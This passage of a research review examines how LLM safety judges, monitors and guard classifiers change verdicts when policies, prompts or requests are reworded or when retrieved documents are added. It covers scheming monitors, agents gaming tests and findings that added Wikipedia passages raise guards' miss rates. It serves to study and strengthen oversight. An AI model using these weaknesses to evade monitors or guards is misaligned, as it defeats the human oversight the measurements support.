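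Vaugrante and Hagendorff included the correct answer in every prompt, as Hua and colleagues did in their marking, which makes the task easier. The accuracy figure is also somewhat inflated, because they took the majority verdict as the truth where at least 90% of the designs agreed. They didn't test paraphrases or rerun the same prompt, so we can't calculate an excess flip rate from their results.

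One study found that more detailed instructions barely changed judges' accuracy, but the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. In a safety judge, the same kind of shift would mean fewer misses and more false alarms. Its accuracy could look the same under two sets of instructions while its miss rate, which a certificate would have to bound, was quite different.

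### Why ratings flip more than choices

Rewording a judge's instructions can change more ratings on a five-point scale than answers to a yes/no question, because the scale has four boundaries between ratings and the question has only one. Suppose a judge's impressions of the texts are spread evenly along a scale five units wide, and a rewording raises them all by a quarter of a unit. About 5% of the texts lie close enough below any given boundary to cross it, so 20% of the five-point ratings change. If the program records only whether each text falls above or below one boundary, 5% of the results change.

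Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this on coherence by counting ratings of 4 or 5 as high and everything else as low. The average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so more than half of it came from the scale having more than two levels. The remaining loss was still larger than the 0.057 for factuality. Most of the original rating changes were by a single point, which has little effect on an average but can change what gets blocked when a developer blocks everything rated 4 or above.

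The two-way verdict hides changes in the judge's impressions but doesn't prevent them. In the example above, the impressions moved just as far in both cases. Subasic and colleagues found that yes/no verdicts matched more often than ratings did, but showed lower agreement after correcting for chance. The comparison is imperfect because many of the yes/no questions were subjective, such as whether a response is interesting.

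Choosing between two responses may be easier than rating one, since the judge can compare them directly and doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found that models' relative preferences were often consistent but their absolute ratings were not. The advantage disappears when the two responses are about equally good. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the judges kept picking winners between responses even when the average scores they gave them separately differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10.

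A model's judgement seems to be partly separate from the step that puts it into the requested answer format. Feldhus and colleagues traced which components of five open models affect a rating and which affect a yes/no label for the same text. Both relied on a shared set of components in the middle and later layers, followed by components specific to each format. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the shared judgement is fairly stable, but the final step of turning it into an answer is fragile.

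The same fragility might explain why verdicts flip when the instructions are paraphrased. The components found with reworded instructions overlapped with the original ones about as much as components found from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. However, the study aimed to explain changes of format, and it didn't show that paraphrase flips arise in the last step.

### Why similar prompts can still disagree

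Subasic and colleagues found no evidence that developers can replace this testing by checking that a new wording is close in meaning to the old one. They measured closeness with a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can compare meanings. Their wordings had similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, while agreement ranged from 0 to 0.7. The correlation between similarity and agreement was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

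This result is partly due to every pair scoring between 0.92 and 0.95, which leaves hardly any variation for predicting agreement. A set that included bad paraphrases would probably show some relationship. But this narrow range is the one that matters to a developer, since nobody would propose a wording that obviously asks for something else.

Similarity scores also mostly measure what a sentence is about, while a verdict depends on how strict the judge's standard is. A dense paragraph that takes two readings might pass as "understandable" but fail as "clear and easy to comprehend." Because the two instructions are about the same thing, the embedding model could rate them as nearly identical, and its score would not reflect the difference in strictness that decides borderline cases.

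No simple feature of the wording predicted agreement. Subasic and colleagues compared prompts by the role they give the judge, their grammar, layout, length and choice of verbs, and how strictly they specify the output. Stricter output instructions at first seemed to go with higher agreement between models, but the effect was no longer significant once they held the other features fixed. For now, the only way to find out whether a judge returns the same verdicts under two wordings is to run it more than once with each.

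## Do safety judges and monitors follow the policy or its phrasing?

A safety policy can be reworded in far more ways than a question about whether a statement is accurate, because it has several clauses, some with exceptions, and each clause sets a level of strictness. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges a record of an agent's behaviour and a written policy, and tested whether rewording the policy changed the verdict of safe or unsafe.

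The judges mostly followed the policy. But for three of the five, rewording the policy without changing its meaning flipped about 4% to 8% of verdicts, beyond those that flip when the same wording is run again.

### Three principles

Stability alone would be a poor test, because a judge that called everything unsafe would pass it. Weng and colleagues therefore ask for three things:

1. Rewriting the policy without changing its meaning should leave the verdicts alone.
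2. Making the policy more lenient should flip verdicts from unsafe to safe, and hardly ever the other way.
3. Any flips that remain should fall on ambiguous cases, where people disagree too, and not on clear ones.

They measure the first with the excess flip rate, running the original policy three times at temperature 0 to find the repeat noise. For the second, they write a strict version of the policy, which counts doubtful cases as unsafe, and a lenient version, which leans towards safe in borderline cases. They then count the flips in each direction.

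The third principle requires knowing which cases are clear. The records come from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench and R-Judge. Each ASSEBench record has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one, and a case is clear if the two labels agree.

### What counts as the same policy

The base policy lists six grounds for calling a record unsafe, including helping with illegal activity, sharing user data without authorization, and taking a consequential action that the user didn't verify. A language model rewrote this policy in several ways. The examples below all start from the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

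| Change | The clause afterwards | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | Yes |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." | Yes |
| Exception moved to the front | Sharing is acceptable after verified authorization. Without it, sharing is a violation. | Yes |
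| Weaker obligation | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." | No |
| Safe behaviour first | The agent acts appropriately if it verifies authorization before sharing. Sharing without verification points to unsafe behaviour. | Not quite |
| Irrelevant details | The original clause, with a version number and a review date around it | Yes |

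Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six dimensions: the strength of the obligation (must, should or may), the behaviour covered, the exceptions, who has to justify themselves, the default verdict when the facts are uncertain, and how serious an action must be to count as unsafe. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators marked all six as preserved. Of the rewrites in the grammar, synonym and exception groups, 97% passed the first time, and Weng and colleagues regenerated the rest until they passed. The annotators were able to detect changes in meaning, since they found one in 70% of the rewrites that weakened an obligation or put safe behaviour first.

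This is much more checking than most studies of paraphrase do, but the examples still leave some doubt about whether the rewordings keep the policy's meaning. A company can authorize a disclosure that the customer never consented to, so "verified authorization" and "confirmed consent" are not quite the same. The original clause also only forbids sharing without authorization, while the version that puts the exception first adds that authorized sharing is acceptable, which a strict reader would call a new permission.

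It is also unclear how many rewrites the annotators saw. Weng and colleagues say that every equivalent rewrite in the main analysis passed, but they report annotating 500 pairs. Three equivalent rewrites for each of 500 records would make 1,500 pairs, unless records shared rewrites.

### Results by judge

Four of the judges were small, cheap models of the kind developers use for bulk evaluation. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was a flagship model. The table gives repeat noise as a percentage and excess flip rates in percentage points. The last column gives the share of verdicts that flipped between the strict and lenient policies.

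| Judge | Repeat noise | Grammar | Synonyms | Moved exception | All three | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

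Weng and colleagues highlight that DeepSeek lost 9.1 points (95% interval 3.2 to 14.6) when an exception moved. Gemini lost slightly more when the grammar changed. Gemini also often returned replies that the program couldn't read, and counting each as a flip would raise its overall excess from 7.6 to 26.6 points.

Irrelevant details mattered less. Adding a version number and review notes flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of the four smaller judges' verdicts, before subtracting repeat noise. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but much of that is noise. Claude's 3.5% is harder to attribute to noise, because its repeat noise is so low and all seven of its flips went from safe to unsafe.

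The strict and lenient policies produced far more flips, nearly all in the right direction. Of 516 flips across the five judges, only one went from safe to unsafe. So the judges do respond to what the policy requires.

In Weng and colleagues' results, DeepSeek flipped about 70% of its verdicts when the policy became more lenient and 3.5% when only the phrasing changed. These figures don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength" and can't tell them apart.

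The claim holds up better for smaller changes of meaning. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" gave excess flip rates between −2.5 and 6.1 points, about the same range as the equivalent rewrites. DeepSeek flipped less often under the weaker obligation than on a rerun, but 9.1 points more often when an exception was moved. Even this comparison is inconclusive, because an agent that commits obvious fraud has broken the policy under either wording, so the verdict shouldn't change.

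The flips in response to leniency all went in the right direction, but many were on clear cases, which people had labelled the same under a strict and a lenient standard. A judge that applied those standards as people do would not flip on these cases at all. The four smaller judges flipped on 30% to 68% of them, and only somewhat more often on ambiguous cases (34% to 78%). Some mismatch is to be expected, because the human labels followed ASSEBench's standards and not these two policies. But a judge could get the direction right just by obeying the advice to lean towards safe, without weighing the rest of the policy.

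### Does moving an exception change the policy?

Moving an exception to the front of a policy may draw attention to it. Weng and colleagues accept this, but argue that the policy is a decision rule, that the order of its clauses implies no priority, and that a judge should apply all of it.

That seems right for a judge whose verdicts go into a safety figure. Two lawyers could draft the same rule with the exception first or last, and neither would expect the order to decide a case. Salience would then explain why the verdicts flip, but the flips would still be errors. The harder objection is that some of these rewrites, like the one in the table, turn a conditional ban into a ban plus an explicit permission, so part of the effect may be a response to a real change in the rule.

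Leaving out the moved exceptions weakens the result considerably. The remaining excess is clearly above zero for Gemini under both grammar and synonym changes, and for Claude under grammar changes only. For DeepSeek and both OpenAI models, the intervals or estimates are consistent with no effect. The effect of moved exceptions replicates best, though. When Weng and colleagues later repeated the experiment, it was 9.5 points for DeepSeek and 5.7 for Claude, close to the original values. On a third benchmark with longer records, it was still the largest of the three effects for both models, at 4.1 and 4.6 points.

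One of their case studies suggests how salience might work. An agent had found public-health material online and republished it in a blog post. Both human labels were "safe", and DeepSeek gave the same answer in all three runs with the original policy and again when the policy's grammar was changed. When the policy was reworded with synonyms or an exception was moved, DeepSeek answered "unsafe", saying that the agent hadn't verified its authorization to use copyrighted content. The rewording may have prompted the judge to look for missing authorization, but this is only a plausible account, because a judge's stated reasons may not be what caused its verdict.

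A flip can also be an improvement. In one example from Weng and colleagues, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request. The judge rated the refusal unsafe in every run with the original policy, but safe once the exception came first. They present the flip as a measurement failure, which it is, but the verdict they treat as the baseline looks like the wrong one.

### The frontier judge and flips on clear cases

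GPT-5.6 Sol does well on the first two principles. Equivalent rewrites flipped its verdicts no more often than reruns did, and all 118 flips between the strict and the lenient policy were in the right direction. Weng and colleagues still rate it "Fragile" because 31% of its flips under equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. For the smaller judges, this share was between 18% and 43%.

These percentages are shares of all flips, not the proportion of clear cases that flipped. They include repeat noise, which is 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

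The share also depends on the mix of cases. Claude and DeepSeek judged 100 clear and 50 ambiguous records from ASSEBench, and three of the five main rewrites were equivalent. If a judge's flips fell at random, two thirds would be on clear cases and three fifths of those would be under equivalent rewrites, so the share would be 40%. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the same configuration, and its share of 31% is below that level. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share, 18%, but half of its ASSEBench records were ambiguous, which lowers the share expected by chance to 30%.

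So the 31% shows that single verdicts are unreliable even on some clear cases, but it is not evidence that phrasing changes the frontier judge's verdicts.

However, the excess flip rate of −0.8 may slightly understate GPT-5.6 Sol's sensitivity to wording. Weng and colleagues appear to compare the verdict under each rewrite with the majority of the three original runs, but measure repeat noise by comparing single runs with each other. A majority varies less than a single run, so subtracting this noise removes too much. Suppose a judge answers "unsafe" on a record 95% of the time. Two single runs disagree 9.5% of the time, but a new run disagrees with a majority of three only about 5.7% of the time. With 6.3% repeat noise, a judge unaffected by wording would score between −3.2 and 0, so −0.8 is consistent with a real effect of up to about 2.4 points.

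For the smaller judges, the excess flip rate on clear cases alone is a better measure of the third principle. It was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude, 3.7 for DeepSeek and 6.5 for Gemini's readable replies. For the first three, the rate on ambiguous cases was within about a point of the rate on clear ones, so phrasing affected their verdicts about as often on clear cases as on cases that people find hard.

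### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine the three principles into one number. Let *E* be the excess flip rate under equivalent rewrites (counted as zero if negative), *D* the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go the right way, and *C* the share of flips on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. The Policy Invariance Score is

$$\text{PIS} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 5\,[\,0.4E + 0.3(1-D) + 0.3C\,]\bigr).$$

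GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.54, Claude 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini scores between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how one counts its unreadable replies.

As Weng and colleagues say, the weights are a judgement about which failures matter most. To check how much the results depend on them, they drew 2,000 random sets of weights for the four smaller judges, and GPT-5.4-mini came first in nearly every draw. But the weights also give a misleading picture of how much each component affects the score, which this check doesn't address. *E* has the largest weight, but its value is only a few hundredths, while *C* is around 0.3. *C* accounts for about 87% of the points Claude lost and all of those GPT-5.6 Sol lost. The score therefore mostly measures *C*, the component that includes repeat noise and depends on the mix of cases.

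*C* can also lower a judge's score when the judge improves. Suppose a judge flips ten times, and three of those flips are on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. *C* is then 30%, and with no other deductions the judge scores 0.55. If a better version still makes those three flips but only two of the other seven, *C* rises to 60% and the score falls to 0.10.

Weng and colleagues chose the multiplier of 5 so that the worst result would land near zero. They then report that judges differ "by more than a factor of 20" (0.70 against 0.03), but with a multiplier of 1, the same two results would be 0.94 and 0.81.

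Their Judge Card is more useful than the score. It lists the three components separately, along with the policy, the benchmark, the model version, the date, the temperature, the number of reruns and the treatment of unreadable replies. The date matters because results changed in the later rerun, even under the same policy. Gemini's excess fell from 7.6 points to 3.2, and DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. Weng and colleagues suspect that the providers had changed the models without renaming them.

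### Why a second policy changes the ranking

Weng and colleagues also wrote a second policy, based on ASSEBench's risk categories, and had the annotators certify 750 new rewrites. GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller judges, with an excess of 1.1 points, to the most sensitive, with 6.1. Claude's excess fell from 3.6 to 0.5 points and Gemini's from 7.6 to 1.9, while DeepSeek's rose from 3.5 to 4.3. DeepSeek had been rated "Unreliable" under the first policy, but under the second it had the highest score of the judges with a single score.

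Some of this reversal arises because the first ranking used both benchmarks and the second used only ASSEBench. On ASSEBench alone, the models were nearly tied under the first policy, with an excess of 3.2 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 3.6 for both Claude and DeepSeek. GPT-5.4-mini had looked better because its excess on R-Judge was −2.9 points.

Claude's improvement is partly due to increased noise. Its excess flip rate fell, but its repeat noise rose from 0.7% to 7.6%, so its total flip rate roughly doubled, from about 4% to 8%.

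The remaining differences probably come from which records are borderline. A policy sets the line between safe and unsafe, and each judge is unsure about different records near that line. For any two judges, fewer than a fifth of the records that flipped for either one flipped for both. Changing the policy gives each judge a new set of borderline records, so we have no reason to expect the same ranking.

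A judge's consistency also depends on what it is asked. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions fixed and asked about six criteria at once. Across six language versions of the same advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash's chance-corrected agreement with itself was 0.83 on whether the response contained warnings, but only 0.46 on whether it was safe. A policy based on explicit features of the text may be easier to apply consistently than one that asks for a broad assessment.

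These results describe a model together with the exact instructions it was tested with. They provide little evidence of how the same model would behave with another organisation's policy, particularly one with hundreds of clauses, because Weng and colleagues did not test a policy that long.

### Judges that are stable because they ignore the instructions

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite failure, where a judge keeps its verdict even though the meaning of the criteria has changed. They took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians write the criteria for a good medical answer. Mistral-7B, a small model, reversed the meaning of each criterion, and the researchers inspected the results by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed the same answers under both versions. It reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of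 the answers written by Google's Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Meta's Llama.

Nearly all the other verdicts were "not met" both times. These made up 82.4% of the total for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama. One explanation is that the judge defaults to "not met" largely regardless of the criterion. Another is that "not met" was sometimes correct both times. If one criterion asks for the correct dose of a drug and its reverse asks for an incorrect dose, an answer that mentions no dose fails both. The true rate of ignored reversals is therefore probably lower than the 83.2% (Gemma) and 67.8% (Llama) that Bagaria and colleagues call inconsistent.

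Another of their experiments suggests that the judge was weak. They kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer written to satisfy it and one written to violate it. The judge told them apart correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, reversed them in 17.8%, and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, and the judges in the strict-to-lenient test clearly responded to their instructions, so there is little reason to expect failures of this size from current models.

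Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion alone, and it did much better than chance. They take this as a sign that the criterion's wording influences the verdict, but acknowledge that the result may just reflect that some criteria are harder to meet.

Still, a judge that returns "not met" for every criterion would have an excess flip rate of zero under any paraphrase. Weng and colleagues included their second principle to catch this, but their score misses it because it uses only the direction of the strict-to-lenient flips, when it should also use their number. A judge that flipped one verdict in 200, from unsafe to safe, would get the maximum score for direction, and if it never flipped under the other rewrites, its overall score would be a perfect 1.

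### Monitors under different prompts

For monitors, the available comparisons use prompts that differ by much more than a paraphrase. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as monitors on 3,010 responses, half of them containing misbehaviour such as insecure code or gaming a test. One prompt asked only for a verdict. Another also asked the monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour, and a third began with a few labelled examples. The table gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

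| Monitor | Verdict only | With quoted evidence | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% / 32% | 25% / 50% | 18% / 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 41% | 13% / 53% | 22% / 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 36% | 7% / 58% | 11% / 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 39% | 20% / 36% | 30% / 29% |

Asking for evidence lowered every miss rate but raised three of the four false alarm rates. The increase in false alarms is unexpected, because the prompt told the monitor to be conservative and to report no misbehaviour if the evidence was insufficient. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt mostly trades one kind of error for the other. That fits most of the table, although Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds when it had to quote evidence.

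Asking for evidence can also have the reverse effect. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) had GPT-5 read other models' chains of thought and decide whether an irrelevant detail or a direct instruction had influenced their answers. GPT-5 judged the same reasoning under three prompts: the original, one that let it choose its own method, and one that required it to quote relevant passages first and answer no if it found none. On coding tasks with a direct instruction about which software library to use, detection rates were 94%, 65% and 44%, in that order. On multiple-choice questions where the prompt stated the answer outright, they were 60%, 59% and 58%.

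The difference may come from the definition of a positive verdict. On the multiple-choice questions, the prompts had the same three labels, and any acknowledgement of the hint counted as a detection. On the coding tasks, a positive verdict under the original prompt meant that the detail had played a role, while under the other two it meant that the detail, rather than the user's request, "drove" the choice. The second definition is stricter, so some of the drop could be a correct response to it. The comparison also covers only cases where the model's behaviour had changed, so it measures the change in the miss rate but not in false alarms.

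Duzan and Stickland say that their prompts are not paraphrases, and the prompts in *AutoMonitor-Bench* aren't either. Neither study measures how often a monitor's verdict changes under an equivalent rewording. The closest evidence comes from work on safety judges, which also read records of agents. That work suggests an effect of a few points that varies with the model and the policy. We don't yet know whether this result carries over to a monitor looking for hidden sabotage.

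### Does a threshold carry over to a new prompt?

Many monitors return a score, and a person reviews anything above a threshold that developers choose. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, define a monitor as a model plus its prompt. Their monitors read an agent's actions and give a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They tried 15 prompts and found that picking the best one worked about as well as optimising the prompt for much longer. With one open model, Kimi K2.6, the best of the 15 performed 0.19 better than a minimal prompt, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.1.

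That scale measures how well the scores rank harmful records above harmless ones, at false alarm rates of up to 20%. It doesn't use a fixed threshold, so two prompts can do equally well on it and still need different thresholds. Suppose that harmless records score from 2 to 4 and harmful ones from 6 to 8 under one prompt, and that rewording the prompt raises every score by two points. The ranking stays the same. But a rule that flags every score of 5 or above, which separated the two groups perfectly under the first prompt, now also flags the harmless records that score 5 or 6.

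None of these three monitoring studies sets a threshold under one prompt and tests it under another, so they don't show how large such shifts are. Until someone measures this for a given monitor, changing its prompt is a reason to set the threshold again using records scored under the new wording.

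## Do safety classifiers give paraphrased content the same label?

A safety classifier with fixed instructions and a fixed threshold gives most texts the same label when someone rewords them. In the best measurements, the label changes for a few percent of texts or less. These measurements mostly cover harmless text, and there is much less evidence on unsafe text, which a bound on the miss rate would have to cover.

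### Six guard models

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each guard reads a response, estimates the probability that it is safe, and labels it unsafe if that score is below 0.5. In the paper's opening example, a guard scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 and the refusal "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, so it labelled the second one unsafe.

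The two sentences aren't quite paraphrases, since only the second calls the conversation unsafe, and that word may have lowered the score. But a refusal is harmless either way, so the 0.41 is still an error, though an unusual one. Pinneri and Louizos had Llama Guard 3 8B score a set of hand-written refusals, each as the reply to many different prompts. Every refusal averaged about 0.96 or higher, but most had at least one prompt where the score differed from the standard refusal's by more than 0.75.

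For the main test, a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote responses to prompts from a hate-speech dataset. It then paraphrased each response several times and discarded any paraphrase it judged to have changed the meaning. Each response and its remaining paraphrases form a set, which counts as flipped if any paraphrase gets a different label from the original. The table gives the percentage of flipped sets by the original response's score, before the consistency training that was the paper's main purpose.

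| Guard | Original unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Original ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Original safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Label flips in the ambiguous band are expected, because a small change in score can cross the threshold. In the unsafe band, the score has to rise by at least 0.25 for the label to flip, so flip rates of 36% to 75% look alarming.

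### What a 50% flip rate counts

A set counts as flipped if even one paraphrase in it gets a different label, so the flip rate grows with the size of the set. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of getting a different label, a set of *n* paraphrases flips with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one paraphrase, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Under the same independence assumption, a 50% flip rate implies a 13% chance per paraphrase in sets of five, but 3.4% in sets of twenty. Real flips probably cluster on borderline texts, so the rate grows more slowly than this, but it still grows. Flip rates for whole sets are therefore not comparable with those for judges that compare two wordings at a time.

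The bands also contain very different numbers of responses. Pinneri and Louizos don't publish the counts, but we can estimate them from the percentages. In a second breakdown, Llama Guard 3 8B flipped on 59.09% of the sets whose original scored below 0.5. The smallest number of sets that could give that percentage is 22, with 13 flips. Those 22 would include the entire unsafe band, so the 50% in the table is probably based on a couple of dozen responses at most. Even 13 out of 22 has a 95% interval from about 39% to 77%.

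There must be far more responses above the threshold, in the safe band. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate of 0.06% there requires at least 1,500 responses, since one flip among fewer would round to a higher figure. If Llama Guard 3 8B judged the same responses, its flip rate of 0.54% above the threshold means that at least eight sets flipped. So the numbers of sets that flipped in each direction were not very different. The percentages are so far apart mainly because Llama Guard called very few responses unsafe. Its flip rate over all sets was a little over 1%.

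Pinneri and Louizos also report an average flip rate of 44.5% for this guard. This is the unweighted mean of the three bands, so a couple of dozen responses count twice as much as all the others combined.

The figure of about 1% is a fair guide to how the guard would treat mostly harmless traffic. It doesn't bound the miss rate, because that depends on truly unsafe responses, and the bands are based only on the guard's own first score. If the guard wrongly scored a harmless response at 0.2 and correctly scored its paraphrases at 0.9, the set would count as a flip in the unsafe band. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* reports false alarm rates on paraphrases of 5% to 92% across five classifiers. These are not flip rates, since a guard may reject the original as well.

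### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

Qwen 1.5 4B wrote the responses, paraphrased them and then checked its own paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested this check on a public set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They report a precision of over 90%, meaning that more than nine in ten accepted pairs match. But their appendix gives a precision of 64% for a simple yes-or-no check. Precision reached 92% only when they also dropped every pair on which the model was less than 98% confident, which discarded more than nine tenths of the true matches.

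The 64% probably understates the filter's precision on the paraphrases themselves. A filter's precision is higher when more of the candidates are good, and only a quarter of the public pairs match in meaning, whereas most sentences from a model told to paraphrase presumably do. However, a model may tend to approve its own mistakes, and a single bad paraphrase can change the result for a whole set.

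Some of the published paraphrases change the meaning. Llama Guard 3 8B scored "Don't let anyone in." at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." at 0.90. The word "unauthorized" changes an instruction to keep everyone out into ordinary security advice, so a higher score is reasonable.

The paraphrasing model may also refuse to rewrite harmful text. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a manual review of 50 machine-made paraphrases, about 14% to 20% of which were refusals. A classifier that labels a refusal safe is correct, but a comparison with the original text's label counts this as a flip from unsafe to safe.

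### Guards from 2026

The most careful recent measurement is *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), which tests guards that decide whether to allow each action before an agent takes it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 1,220 labelled steps from 58 user requests and reworded only the request, leaving the agent's actions and everything it had read unchanged. Each request had six English rewordings: one with typos, four by Gemini 3.8 Flash in different styles, and one by a person. As a control, they also changed only the spacing, which is nearly the same as rerunning the prompt.

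After the flips caused by changing only the spacing are subtracted, rewording flipped at most 1.4% of verdicts for any general-purpose guard. Guards trained for agents did no better, and two did worse, with 1.8% for AgentDoG and 3.5% for ShieldAgent. The subtraction makes a large difference for some models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.4% to 14.9% of its verdicts when the request was reworded, but it also changed 12.7% when only the spacing changed.

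This experiment also helps with a worry about earlier studies, that paraphrases written by models may be easier for guards to handle than those written by people. The human paraphrases were only slightly harder here. Averaged over the 18 guards that saw the request, they flipped 3.9% of verdicts, compared with 3.3% to 3.7% for the four machine-written styles and 2.6% for the spacing control.

The main limitation is that the reworded request is only a small part of what these guards read. Gemini 3.8 Flash never changed a verdict under any rewording, but it also gave the same 3,660 verdicts when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request. Its stability shows only that its verdicts on this benchmark didn't depend on the request. In about 60% of the steps, the agent's notes or the earlier history restate most of the request, so other guards could partly ignore it too. Rewording the agent's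 reasoning or the text of its actions could have a larger effect.

### Models that refuse one phrasing and answer another

A model's decision to refuse a request works much like a safety classifier and can be just as inconsistent. To study this, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built a corpus called ParaGuard, described in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They sampled 2,000 harmless requests that look somewhat risky and had five variants made of each, which left about 10,000 prompts after filtering. To pass the filters, a variant had to be similar in meaning to the original, differ from it by more than a few letters, and get a middling risk score from three automatic classifiers.

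The similarity filter is loose. It accepts a score of 0.60, and Subasic and colleagues found that even much closer wordings can produce different verdicts. Some variants also deliberately soften or harden a key word, so a refusal of the harder version might reflect a real difference in meaning.

For each refused prompt, Anonto and colleagues find the five most similar prompts that the model answered. They then calculate a "confusion index" from how much the refused prompt differs from these neighbours in the model's representations of the words, its predictions of each next word, and the prompt's overall predictability to the model. The *confusion rate* is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the *confusion depth* is the standard deviation of the index.

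| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion rate among refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 40.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.4% |

Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen 3 8B's refusals are more consistent than Mistral 7B's, because the two models refuse equally often but have very different confusion rates. The index doesn't support this conclusion, because all three of its components measure how much the refused prompt differs from its neighbours. If a model refused a prompt but answered five near-copies of it, the index would be close to zero even though the model was plainly inconsistent. A high index means that the refused prompt, as the model processed it, was quite unlike its neighbours. The neighbours can also come from anywhere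 in the corpus, so they need not be paraphrases of the refused prompt.

The refusal rates are more informative because they limit the flip rate. Two random phrasings of a request get different treatment only if the model refuses exactly one of them, so the flip rate between them can't be more than about twice the refusal rate. The maximum is roughly 9% for Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and 4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The refusal rate hardly limits the flip rate for Llama 2 13B, which refused most of the corpus. These limits depend on how refusals were detected. The researchers searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't", so a helpful answer that opened with an apology would count as a refusal.

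### Harmless documents in the context

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. If the guard sees the combined text, it has to label the same question alongside different documents. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and the two gpt-oss models, adding five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries.

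The passages changed the guards' labels on an average of 10.9% of queries, ranging from about 3% for the most stable guard to 24% for Llama Guard 4. Every query was harmful, so the 72% of changes that went to "safe" were new misses. The miss rate rose by 7.3 points. When the guards judged a model's response instead of the query, their labels changed in 8.4% of cases.

These figures include random variation between runs, because She and colleagues compared single runs at temperature 0. But that variation alone would produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other, so the 72% shows a real effect of the documents. The documents also affected the labels of 1,569 harmless queries, where the guards flipped about 14% of the time and two thirds of those flips corrected a false alarm. Adding encyclopedia text apparently makes the guards more likely to label a query safe, whether or not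 it is.

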